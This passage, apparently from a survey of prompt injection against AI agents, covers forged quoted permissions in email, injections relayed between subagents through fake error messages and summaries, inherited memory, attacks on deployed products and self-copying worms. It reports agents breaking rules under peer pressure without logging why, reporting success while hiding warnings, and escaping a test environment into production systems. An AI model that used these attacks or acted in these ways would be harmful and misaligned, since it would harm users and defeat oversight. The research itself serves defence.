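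In one run, a user named Michelle asked for a summary of messages about staff training. In the original email, a colleague claimed that someone in compliance had cleared Michelle's assistant to send confirmations. The assistant flagged the claim as unverified and sent nothing. The attacker then put the permission into a forged earlier message from Michelle, quoted at the bottom of the email. This time the assistant reported the quote as Michelle's own words and offered to reply. A vaguer version of the quote failed because the assistant decided that a formal audit record needed her personal approval. The third attempt had her mention training confirmations in passing and added that other departments had already replied. The assistant confirmed her team's attendance without asking her.

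This failure differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The assistant could identify the quote as part of an email, but it was wrong about whether Michelle had written it, and no marker in the context window could have corrected that error.

The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so repetition accounts for only part of the jump from 0.67%. The attacking model's instructions had recommended forged quotes from the start. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried the best emails, unchanged, on other companies' models. These emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% for the plain emails. The rates were 89.3% and 32.7% on GPT-5.2, and 92.6% and 49.7% on Gemini 3 Pro.

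These rates depend on the set-up. The system prompt told the assistant to send a reply without asking the user whenever it judged one appropriate. Its only tool was for sending email, so it couldn't look for the quoted message in Michelle's sent folder. It typically sent a short business reply, and a request for her passport number might well have made it more careful. The rates are also per scenario, after as many as 45 emails. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, counts single submissions instead and finds that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public contests achieved their goal.

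In a second version of the attack, the researchers told the attacker to use only arguments and no invented permissions. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. One successful email asked the assistant to confirm a conference appearance, supplied the text of the reply, and described the task as normal for an assistant. The researchers treat the figure as only a rough indication because the attacker sometimes invented a permission anyway. In one such case, an assistant that had nearly sent a reply earlier in the series became more guarded when a later email claimed a standing arrangement with the user.

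### Permission that spreads without an attack

An agent can also misjudge what its user has permitted when nobody is lying to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague. The colleague then asks for something outside that permission. In some runs this request came immediately, and in others it followed one to ten ordinary requests that the assistant had handled.

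They also wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague makes two requests in one email. In one, a paralegal asks a lawyer's assistant to update the status of a patent case, which the assistant may do, and to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable, which only the lawyer may decide. In half of the runs, the user had stated a limit, such as requiring approval for anything sent to outside firms. The table shows how often, in percent, each model did what it should not have done. A dash means there is no figure for that model.

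| Model | New kind of request, no history | New kind of request, with history | Two requests, no stated limit | Two requests, stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.0 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 24.2 | – | – |

Conversation history helped all three models without making them more prone to refuse permitted requests. They carried out over 90% of those requests with or without it. A run of ordinary requests apparently shows the model what the user intends. But a patient attacker can also manipulate the early exchanges to change what looks normal later.

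Some of the errors in the history test are debatable. In one conversation, the user tells the assistant that it can "make or update tasks" when a colleague asks. The colleague later asks it to mark a task as high priority, and the test counts compliance as an error. Many people would call that an update. In their instructions for generating the data, the researchers describe such neighbouring requests as the most ambiguous type, and they make up 82 of the 300 conversations.

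Models have similar trouble with privacy. Schneier, in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes the abstracts of two papers. In one, the share of personal details that GPT-5 improperly disclosed from its memory rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and prompts about privacy led models to share everything or nothing. In the other, training on only 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced improper disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks. Training therefore seems able to correct some of this weakness by giving models practice in judging contexts.

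### The proof

Better judgment helps an agent only when it has evidence to judge by. In an appendix, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove what happens when it has none. Let *w* be a state of the world, including facts the agent can't observe, such as who owns an email address. Let *V* be a verification set-up, the checks available to the agent. In state *w* the agent receives an observation *O*(*w*), which contains the evidence it has verified and everything it has read but not verified. A policy π gives the probability π(*o*, *a*) that the agent takes action *a* after observing *o*.

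Now take two states. In *w*⁺ the action is appropriate. In *w*⁻ it is inappropriate, and an attacker can bring about the unverified part of the observation using only inputs under its control. Suppose that both states give the agent the same observation *o*, and write *p* for π(*o*, *a*). The agent can't act differently in the two states, so it takes the action with probability *p* in both. It wrongly acts in *w*⁻ with probability *p*, and wrongly holds back in *w*⁺ with probability 1 − *p*. Then

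π(*O*(*w*⁻), *a*) + [1 − π(*O*(*w*⁺), *a*)] = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation gets one of the two states wrong every time.

In Maria's case, *w*⁺ is a world in which the hotel really uses the registration service, and *w*⁻ is one in which an attacker invented it. The reply is the same in both, so an assistant that sends the passport number 30% of the time leaks it in 30% of attacks and withholds it from 70% of honest hotels. The proof uses no facts about language models, so it applies equally to a human travel agent with the same email and no telephone. OpenAI's post says a maximally intelligent model should resist social engineering better than a person does. The theorem is compatible with that, because intelligence helps an agent notice differences between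 situations, and these two look identical to the agent.

#### When acting stops being worthwhile

The theorem treats the two errors alike, but in practice one may be much rarer or much more expensive than the other. Let *q* be the share of such messages that are attacks, *B* the benefit of sending the number to an honest hotel, and *H* the harm of sending it to an attacker. If refusing costs nothing beyond the lost benefit, sending is better on average when

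(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, which is the same as *q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a completed registration is worth €20 to Maria and a stolen passport number costs her €2,000. The threshold is then 20/2,020, or just under 1%, and the assistant should refuse all of these messages if a larger share are attacks. If 5% of the messages were attacks, sending the passport number would be worthwhile only if the harm were below €380. For a reply that only confirms an arrival time, with a benefit of €20 and a possible harm of €30, the assistant could tolerate attacks in up to 40% of messages.

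If the share of messages that are attacks is fixed, either always sending passport numbers or never sending them works at least as well as sending them some of the time. But an assistant that sends them because only 0.5% of messages are attacks gives attackers a reason to write more, and the share may soon pass 1%.

Asking Maria is a third option. If asking takes €1 of her time, she knows the answer, and 5% of messages are attacks, then asking gains an average of €18 per message. Always sending would lose an average of €81 per message, and always refusing would gain nothing.

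### How far "always" reaches

The theorem assumes a pair of states that look the same, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state in the appendix that it does not prove every deployment has such a pair. In the abstract, they go further and suggest that an adversary can *always* construct a context in which a blocked action looks legitimate. They argue informally that attackers can invent an endless variety of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. That is plausible for an assistant with a broad job, but it may be false for a single, well-defined action. If the travel company had a complete and correct list of hotel addresses, no honest hotel would use an unlisted one, and a false claim about an address would no longer fool the assistant. If the list had gaps, the assistant would again face the theorem's trade-off, because it would have to either refuse some honest hotels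 or trust some unlisted addresses.

The theorem also does not set a minimum for an agent's overall error rate. Suppose the assistant can check whether an address appears on the hotel's website. Suppose also that 90% of honest requests use an address listed there, as do 2% of attacks, because a few attackers have broken into the site. If the assistant sends passport numbers only to listed addresses, it refuses 10% of honest requests and leaks the numbers in 2% of attacks. The two error rates add up to 12%, not 100%. The theorem still applies to cases in which an honest request and an attack look identical.

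Tests of agents with more information to check against support this. *ClawSafety* (2026) tried to manipulate an agent through emails from senders it trusted, and several designs failed before one worked consistently. The agent's main defence was to compare any change an email claimed with all the other sources it could read. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison into software around the agent. They wrote 320 attacks on tasks in which the agent must rely on what it reads. For example, a user asks it to pay the latest electricity bill, and the bill includes a false note about a service charge payable to another account. Before each payment or similar action, the software checks whether the trustworthy evidence alone supports it. This reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of its tasks when no one was attacking.

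The paper does not seem to have drawn a scholarly rebuttal so far. In *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post on securing a coding agent, the developer Daniel Vaughan accepts the paper's conclusion too readily, presenting it as one of two formal proofs that no one can fully solve prompt injection. The other, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), concerns defences that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. Such a defence can't make every output safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged. That theorem does not cover systems that reject or redirect some prompts, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem depends on the matching pair. Many people in the field share the pessimism. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that developers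 can contain the problem but not solve it. This view is mostly a judgment from experience, and neither theorem establishes it for every system.

Guarantees against particular harms are possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. If, before the agent reads any untrusted text, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use, then an injection can't make the agent reveal anything it would not have revealed anyway. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one tool call. It covers leaks but not other harmful actions, and it excludes systems of several agents. The agent also loses abilities, much as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would predict. Without the email tool, for example, it can't answer the message it has just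 read.

Asking the user removes the ambiguity only if the user knows more than the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on three coding agents in which a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer. The agents asked for approval before running the command in the comment, as they do by default. But they told the user that the maintainer had left a fix, so the user would probably have approved it.

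## How one agent's message becomes another agent's instruction

The coding agents told their users, in their own words, that a maintainer had left a fix. Their summaries did not show that a stranger had written the comment. When several agents work together, another agent often reads such a summary and may act on it without asking anyone.

### From a web page to an order

Suppose Maria's travel company splits her assistant into three agents. An orchestrator talks to Maria, a browsing subagent reads websites, and a booking subagent holds her card details. Maria asks for a car from Lisbon airport, and the orchestrator sends the browsing subagent to find one. It opens a transfer firm's page, where an attacker has added a sentence claiming that a booking is valid only after the customer verifies their card at a certain web address.

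In the browsing agent's context window, the sentence appears inside the markers for a tool result. The browsing agent then reports that the car costs €35 and that the customer must first verify the card at the given address. This is a fair summary, but it no longer presents the condition as a claim from a web page. The orchestrator also receives the report as a tool result, but from a subagent it sent to find this information. It tells the booking agent to verify Maria's card at that address and then book the car. That message is the booking agent's assignment, and it usually arrives inside the markers for a user's request.

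The markers at each step identify only the agent that wrote the latest version. The attacker's sentence began as a tool result, at the lowest level of the instruction hierarchy, and reached the booking agent with a user's authority, although no agent knowingly ranked a tool result above its user. The rewording also makes the command harder to detect. A filter on incoming web pages might catch a clumsy command, but the booking agent receives an ordinary sentence in the orchestrator's style.

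The orchestrator can't solve this by distrusting its subagents. It delegates the reading to avoid reading every page itself, and if it opened the page to check the report, it would find the same false sentence. It could require a source for each claim, but then it would depend on the browsing agent to match each claim to the right source.

### Fake error messages

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) distinguish the data that agents exchange from metadata, the status reports, error messages and progress updates that an orchestrator uses to decide which agent to call next. Their attacks imitate the metadata. In the simplest version, the user asks to see the contents of a file. The file contains program code and a fake error message that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. A subagent reports the error, and the orchestrator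 has the file run. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the user's machine. Triedman and colleagues call the subagents confused deputies that launder the attacker's request.

They tested three open-source frameworks for building systems of agents: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In their main attack, a web page directs the system to download a second file, which contains the code. They used two wordings of the user's request and three fake errors, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt, in percent. The Gemini models did not work with CrewAI.

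| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task list | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without one | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems. Simple averages of the rates in the table are mostly higher, from 48.5% to 76.5%.

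For comparison, Triedman and colleagues had the user ask directly for a reverse shell. GPT-4o never opened one, although it ran the same kind of code 58% to 90% of the time when the code arrived with a fake error. GPT-4o mini complied with the direct request 6% of the time, and the two Gemini models did so about 40% of the time. Three older injection templates almost never worked on any system. The researchers conclude that a system can be open to hijacking even if each of its agents resists prompt injection.

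The numbers don't fully establish that, because the comparison changes two things at once. A direct request for a reverse shell is openly harmful, while the fake error hides the harm and offers a way to finish the user's task. A single agent with the same tools might also fall for the fake error. Testing that agent on the same web page would show how much the handover between agents adds.

The logs give more direct evidence that information gets lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. Reports can evidently omit warnings as well as the origin of a claim. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third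 agent executed it.

More capable models were sometimes easier to attack. In one variant on CrewAI, a web page contained instructions to collect the user's personal details and send them to the attacker, a task with several steps. The attack succeeded in 27% of attempts when all the agents used GPT-4o and in 3% when they all used GPT-4o mini. Triedman and colleagues think the more capable orchestrator carried out the steps more reliably. All these models date from 2024, so the rates are no guide to current models.

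### Whether agents trust their peers

In 2025, Lupinacci and colleagues ran a cleaner test of trust by keeping the request the same and changing only who made it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) reports that models in this test complied with malicious requests from a peer agent 100% of the time, including models that had resisted the identical request when it came directly. Those models are the stronger evidence of trust in peers, because only the sender had changed. The 100% figure alone is weak evidence, since a model that obeys everyone also obeys its peers.

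Other evidence suggests that this trust depends on what the peer writes. The security company Check Point put an agent in a simulated finance team and prohibited it from opening a certain folder, although the report it had to write required a file from that folder. The agent could obey only by leaving the file alone and asking someone for help. As it worked, it read messages from ten teammates on a shared board, which the researchers had written in advance. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* reports that, without any persuasion, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs. When teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, the rate fell to 11%. Arguments about costs and appeals to return a favour also lowered it, and rates across the three approaches ranged from 9% to 17%.

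Watching teammates change their behaviour had the opposite effect. In a separate series, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed its position and in 98% when eight did. It never gave a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations, so a person reading its logs would not have learned of the influence. Check Point tested only one model and tuned the scenario so that the agent started out undecided, which makes large shifts easier to produce. But the pattern fits Triedman and colleagues' results. An agent may recognise an argument for breaking a rule as an attempt at persuasion but treat an error message or a teammate's progress update as information about the work.

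Laurmaa links the experiment to an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left notes for one another in a shared software cache, and no outside attacker had written any of them. One agent noted that the exploit was outside its intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

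#### Fourteen ways in

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared injections between agents with other routes into the same system. They built a pipeline to analyse financial documents, using an orchestrator and five specialist agents, including one that retrieves company filings and one that checks regulatory compliance. They listed 14 attack vectors and wrote 50 payloads for each, counting an attempt as a success if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. One vector, a subagent's answer containing instructions for the agent reading it, succeeded 36% of the time. Another, an answer formatted like a system message, succeeded 34% of the time.

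They then added four defences. The first attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, with a record of which agents contributed to it. The second filters messages at each agent's boundary, checking their format and length and looking for instructions. The third gives each agent only the tools its role needs. The fourth monitors traffic for unusual patterns, such as a message to an unexpected recipient. The table gives success rates in percent.

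| Where the injection enters | System prompts only | Signatures | Filters | Tool limits | Monitoring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input (3 vectors) | 19 | 19 | 8.4 | 19 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Tool outputs (4 vectors) | 43 | 43 | 9.5 | 34 | 38 | 4.6 |
| Messages between agents (4 vectors) | 31 | 2.8 | 31 | 31 | 24 | 1.2 |
| The orchestrator's coordination (3 vectors) | 28 | 18 | 22 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

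The third row starts lower than the second, the opposite of what one would expect if agents trusted their peers more than anything else they read. But each row uses its own payloads, so the gap may just mean that the attacks on tool outputs were better.

These rates are also high by design, because Paul and Nandy ran every vector on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest result. They revised failed payloads to get past the system prompts but not the four defences, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. They put the overall rate with all four defences at 4.2%, although the last column of their table averages about 3.2% when weighted by vector.

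The strangest result is the effect of the signatures. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so it stops an outsider from slipping a message into the channel. But a browsing agent that has picked up a false claim from a web page still signs its report with a valid signature. Paul and Nandy explain the fall from 31% to 2.8% by saying that injected instructions cannot forge signatures. This suggests that many of their test messages did not come from a real agent's own output. In Maria's example, only the record of contributors could help against the false sentence, and only if the booking agent or the software around it treated anything derived from a web page differently.

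### What a new subagent inherits

An agent can also pass on an injection without writing a message. Many frameworks let an agent create subagents while it works, and each new subagent needs some context to start from. Cai and colleagues examined this context in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. Some OpenClaw subagents handle a single task, while those that stay open for a longer conversation receive the parent's complete state, including its chat history and tool settings.

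If *m*(*a*) is the memory of agent *a*, then a subagent *b* created this way starts with

*m*(*b*) = *m*(*a*)

When a harness copies an agent's memory into each subagent that agent creates, a payload in the main agent's memory spreads to its subagents, to the subagents they create, and so on. The payload doesn't need to contain an instruction to copy itself.

Cai and colleagues showed that a subagent can inherit an instruction given to the agent that created it. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the subagent, but it read the file out when a message contained "popcorn". The researchers had given the original instruction themselves, as a user would, so the test doesn't show whether a stranger could have planted it.

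Copying also makes an attack harder to undo. If the owner deletes the payload from the main agent's memory, existing subagents keep their own copies and may still act on them. OpenClaw's subagents also get nearly all the available tools by default, including the command line, whatever their role. In another demonstration, a subagent made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start at every login. In a third, a subagent whose job was to report the price of Bitcoin shut down another subagent because of an instruction in a message, although only their common parent should have been able to do that.

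Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses on models from five other companies, but they give no success rates. They blame the framework rather than the models. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, have only single-task subagents, which start from a prompt written for their role. A payload reaches a subagent only if the parent puts it into that prompt. Cai and colleagues attribute this advantage to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

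Their main proposal is a capability registry. When an agent creates subagent *b*, it registers a fixed set φ(*b*) of tools and other resources that *b* needs for its role. Ordinary software then intercepts every tool call *x* and permits it only if

*x* ∈ φ(*b*)

No one can change the set afterwards, and a parent can't grant anything it doesn't have. The registry also lets an agent shut down only the subagents it created. For memory, they propose labeling each part by sensitivity and copying only the parts that fit the subagent's role. They also propose keeping a shared log of withdrawn parts, which a subagent would check before relying on anything it inherited.

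Cai and colleagues explain how these measures would have blocked each demonstration. The registry seems sound for the joke-telling subagent, which doesn't need a command line. It would help Maria less, because her booking agent needs the card to do its job, and the registry checks which tool an agent uses but not why. The memory labels would also have to be right from the start, a problem that Cai and colleagues leave to future work.

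### Where injection mostly failed

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had much less success. They put three agents and a stand-in for a human user into a group chat and had them take turns for up to ten messages. All the agents used a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One agent knew a secret and had instructions not to reveal it. Injected prompts mostly failed to extract it, and the one time the agent revealed it, the other two did not repeat it. In other tests, injected prompts were meant to make the agents use a banned word, play a role or write numbers. Success rates in those tests ranged from 0% to 40%, with three to five runs per test.

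Qiao and colleagues also built a small hierarchy with A2A, in which a root agent passed questions about secrets to a subagent that held a secret key. A prompt that told the subagent to ignore confidentiality failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times per trial succeeded in three of five. They take this as evidence that repetition can overcome an agent's instructions.

The results are equally consistent with the agent not weakening at all over repeated attempts. If every attempt had a 6% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 60% of the time, and five single attempts would all fail about 73% of the time. With so few trials, the difference between zero and three successes could also be due to chance.

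The message's claims also seem to have mattered in these tests. A file-reading subagent had instructions not to open sensitive files. When a request for a settings file included a claim that the file was perfectly safe, the attack worked in all five trials. The same request without that claim worked in two of five.

Much of the gap between these results and the earlier ones probably comes from how well the payload fits the agent's job. Triedman and colleagues gave the orchestrator an obstacle to the user's request and an apparent way around it, and an orchestrator is meant to overcome obstacles. In the group chat, repeating the secret would not have helped the two agents that heard it with any task. The injected prompts there also came in openly through the user's stand-in rather than through a subagent's report.

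The designs differ in other ways that affect the rates. Paul and Nandy refined their payloads and kept the worst result of three models, while Qiao and colleagues tried a few prompts a few times on one small model. A small model may also fail to carry out an attack for the same reason it fails at other multi-step tasks, as GPT-4o mini did in the test with personal details. No single figure describes how easily injections pass between agents, and a low rate in one design is weak evidence that a system built differently is safe.

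### Agents that work for different people

Agents in one system share a principal, but when Maria's assistant writes to a hotel's booking agent, their interests partly conflict. The hotel's agent may try to persuade the assistant without doing anything close to an attack.

The persuasion can start before agents exchange any messages. In A2A, each agent advertises itself through an agent card listing its name, address and abilities. Qiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model to choose an agent for 106 requests to book plane tickets, and varied the cards of otherwise similar agents. When one card repeated the same description three times, the models chose it in 89.6% of cases. They chose a description with a positive tone over one with a negative tone about 98% of the time. The cards contained no instructions to the models, so a filter that looks for commands would not have flagged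 them. A malicious agent could win customers this way and receive their details as part of an ordinary booking.

ConVerse is the set of test conversations from which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took their travel examples. In these conversations, an assistant with access to its user's private information talks to an outside agent over several turns to plan a trip, look for a home or arrange insurance. The outside agent is malicious and places its requests among ordinary questions about dates, budgets and preferences. Of the 864 attacks, 611 try to obtain private information, and 253 try to make the assistant misuse its tools or depart from what the user wants. Across seven models, success rates reached 88% for the privacy attacks and 60% for the others.

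Stronger models tended to leak more in these tests. One possible reason is that a good assistant searches the user's files thoroughly and offers whatever seems relevant, which is useful unless the travel agent is dishonest, when it becomes harmful. The privacy attacks also don't need a false command. For instance, a travel agent arranging insurance has good reason to ask about a customer's health, and the assistant has to decide how much detail the insurance requires.

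In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, buyer agents looked for businesses that met a customer's request, wrote to the seller agents and paid one of them. Some sellers invented awards or satisfied customers, warned of dangers at competing businesses, or put prompt injections in their messages. As a buyer, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way only to the most aggressive injections. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections redirected all payments to the manipulative seller.

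Among models released within about a year of one another, results ranged from no payments to all of them, which suggests that training can do a lot against crude injections from a trading partner. Training does less for a buyer that simply judges badly. The buyer agents in the same market also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply counted for far more than a good one, and a seller can exploit that without writing anything false.

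### Demonstrations on deployed products

#### ServiceNow and Amazon Bedrock

Agents on Now Assist, a platform from the business software company ServiceNow, can find one another and hand over tasks. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports a warning from the security company AppOmni about the platform's default settings. In the article's example, an agent with few permissions sorts incoming customer requests. Text in one request makes this agent create an internal task to export a case in full. The platform passes the task to a second agent, which has permission to read customer records. The second agent treats the task as legitimate, collects names, phone numbers and internal notes, and sends them to an outside address that the system wrongly trusts.

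The attacker had no access to the customer records, and neither did the agent that read the malicious request. Only the second agent had access, and it received a task from the first agent without ever reading the attacker's text. ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and changed only its documentation. Owners can require a person to supervise agents with high permissions, or separate agents into teams so that they can't recruit one another. The example shows that a default setting can let an attacker get in through a harmless agent, but AppOmni, which warned of the attack, gave no measure of how often it works.

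Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, attacked a similar arrangement on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. The researchers used a public Amazon demonstration program in which a supervisor agent directs three others. They first worked out how the supervisor distributed requests and which agents it had, then sent payloads through it to a chosen agent. Amazon's built-in filter for prompt attacks, which they tried at Amazon's suggestion, stopped every attack. That result doesn't cover payloads that an attacker revises to get past the filter.

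#### Protocol pivoting

The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) gave a name to attacks that enter through one agent protocol and exploit the trust between that protocol and another. For example, an attacker might inject text through a tool connected by MCP and use the agent that reads it to send tasks to other agents through A2A. *Protocol Pivoting* argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would run alone.

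News reports in October described demonstrations by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, of an attack in which one agent receives a malicious instruction and passes it on as a normal task, and the next agent carries it out without sufficiently checking where it came from. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the receiving system might have rejected the same command if the attacker had sent it directly. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies among the organisations affected.

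The flaws with published severity scores are of an older kind. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, could follow a redirect to an address on an internal network without properly checking it. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests that the outsider could not send. The flaw scored 8 out of 10, and Google fixed it by restricting which addresses the tool may contact. A deceived agent can trigger this kind of flaw, but the fix works whether or not an agent is involved. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

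Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objected that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. That seems right for the step in which one agent passes the instruction to another, since changing the protocol does not change why the second agent obeys. The new name is more useful as a reminder to check each connection between protocols.

#### Spread by stolen credentials

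An attacker who compromises one agent can also reach others without persuading them of anything. Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, showed this on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents in its cloud, and called the attack AgentCorruption. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, a single prompt made an agent request an internal address where Amazon's machines give temporary credentials to the software running on them. This step depended on the agent acting on the attacker's text.

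With the credentials, the attacker could send commands directly to Amazon's cloud, without getting any other agent to read a payload or accept a false report. The default role behind the credentials had far too many permissions. It gave access to other agents in the same account and region, their source code, and users' sessions and stored conversations. Those agents would have been exposed even if they had resisted every prompt injection. Limiting the role to the first agent's own data would have contained the damage.

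Amazon fixed the two parts separately. Zenity Labs reported the problem in December 2025, and by February 2026 Amazon had switched AgentCore entirely to a newer version of the credential service. The excessive permissions remained until at least September 2026. During that time, an attacker who found another way to get the credentials could still have used those permissions.

The two kinds of spread can also combine later in an attack. Zenity Labs, in summaries of the attack on its *Security Research* page, lists the ability to call other agents and to hijack private conversations by tampering with their chat history. An attacker uses stolen credentials to edit a stored conversation, and the agent that later loads it reads the forged lines as its own or its user's words.

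## Instructions that copy themselves or stay in memory

Zenity Labs needed stolen credentials to change what an agent had stored. An attacker can sometimes do the same with text alone, by getting the agent to write the payload into its own memory or files. If the payload also makes the agent repeat it to other agents, it can spread without further work from the attacker. Researchers call such a payload a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

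### The reproduction number

For a payload to spread, another agent must read it, obey it, and reproduce it somewhere that a third agent will read. Suppose an agent that carries the payload reaches *c* clean agents before its owner cleans it up. Each of them obeys with probability *p*, and each one that obeys produces a working copy with probability *s*. The reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology, is the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates while nearly all other agents are still clean:

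*R* = *c* × *p* × *s*

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar formula but combines *p* and *s* into one probability of adoption. It calculates the number of contacts as λ/γ, where λ is the rate at which a carrier passes text to others and γ is the rate at which carriers recover.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that travel assistants like Maria's each write to two new agents a day. 30% of those agents obey the payload, and half of those that obey copy it correctly. If owners clear an infected assistant after two days on average, it reaches four agents, and *R* = 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The first carrier creates 0.6 new ones on average, those create 0.36, and so on. The outbreak ends after an average of 2.5 carriers, including the first.

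If owners take five days instead, each carrier reaches ten agents and *R* is 1.5. The tenth generation then has about 58 carriers on average, and growth continues until few clean agents remain. The outbreak may still die out early by chance, which happens about 37% of the time if every carrier has exactly ten contacts, independent of one another.

The demand for Maria's passport number has a reproduction number of zero, however many assistants obey it, because it contains no instruction to pass the demand on.

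### Three demonstrations from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm for email assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains that these assistants indexed every incoming email and retrieved old ones when they drafted new messages. An assistant could therefore retrieve an email containing the worm's text and copy that text into an outgoing message. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a doctored image instead of text. The image spread a jailbreak among agents that could store images and later show them to one another. According to the paper's title, a single image can jailbreak one million agents.

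Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that in attacks of this kind the memory system does the copying, because it stores text and images exactly as they arrive. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested a payload that the models themselves had to copy. They arranged agents in a line, where the first read an email, PDF or web page and the others refined its output in turn. The payload told each agent to drop its task and repeat the payload to the next one. For comparison, they also tested a simpler payload that only made the first agent pass an instruction to the second.

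When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, the simpler payload rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying one kept spreading to later agents. Copying mattered less when every agent saw the full message history. With more than three agents, it even made data theft somewhat less successful, probably because each agent had to reproduce a long text as well as do its part in the theft.

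Lee and Tiwari also found that attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o, the stronger of their two models, than against GPT-3.5 Turbo. When a self-copying attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored it (66% of failures). For GPT-3.5 the share was 9%. Most failures there happened because the model wasn't capable enough to carry out the attack, and it garbled the copy, made an error or did nothing.

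In a second experiment, 10 to 50 simulated townspeople, all running on GPT-4o, talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and an importance score that a model assigned. Whether the payload spread depended on its importance score. On its own, it scored 1.94 out of 10 and disappeared after three turns because agents stopped recalling it. When the researchers added a line asking for the top score, it scored 10 and reached all ten agents by turn 4.7 on average. That is close to the fastest possible spread, since if each agent has one partner per turn, the number of carriers can at most double, and reaching ten agents takes at least four turns.

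#### Tagging messages from agents

Lee and Tiwari's proposed defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model can tell it from a user's request. Alone, it reduced attack success by only 5%. Another defence, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers altered the payload to get around it. Combining this defence with tagging stopped all attacks. When tagging was combined with an instruction never to change the user's task, 3% of attacks succeeded.

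The researchers wrote their attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might get past tagging. Tags alone had little effect, which fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that a text's style can outweigh the markers around it.

### Payloads that wait in memory

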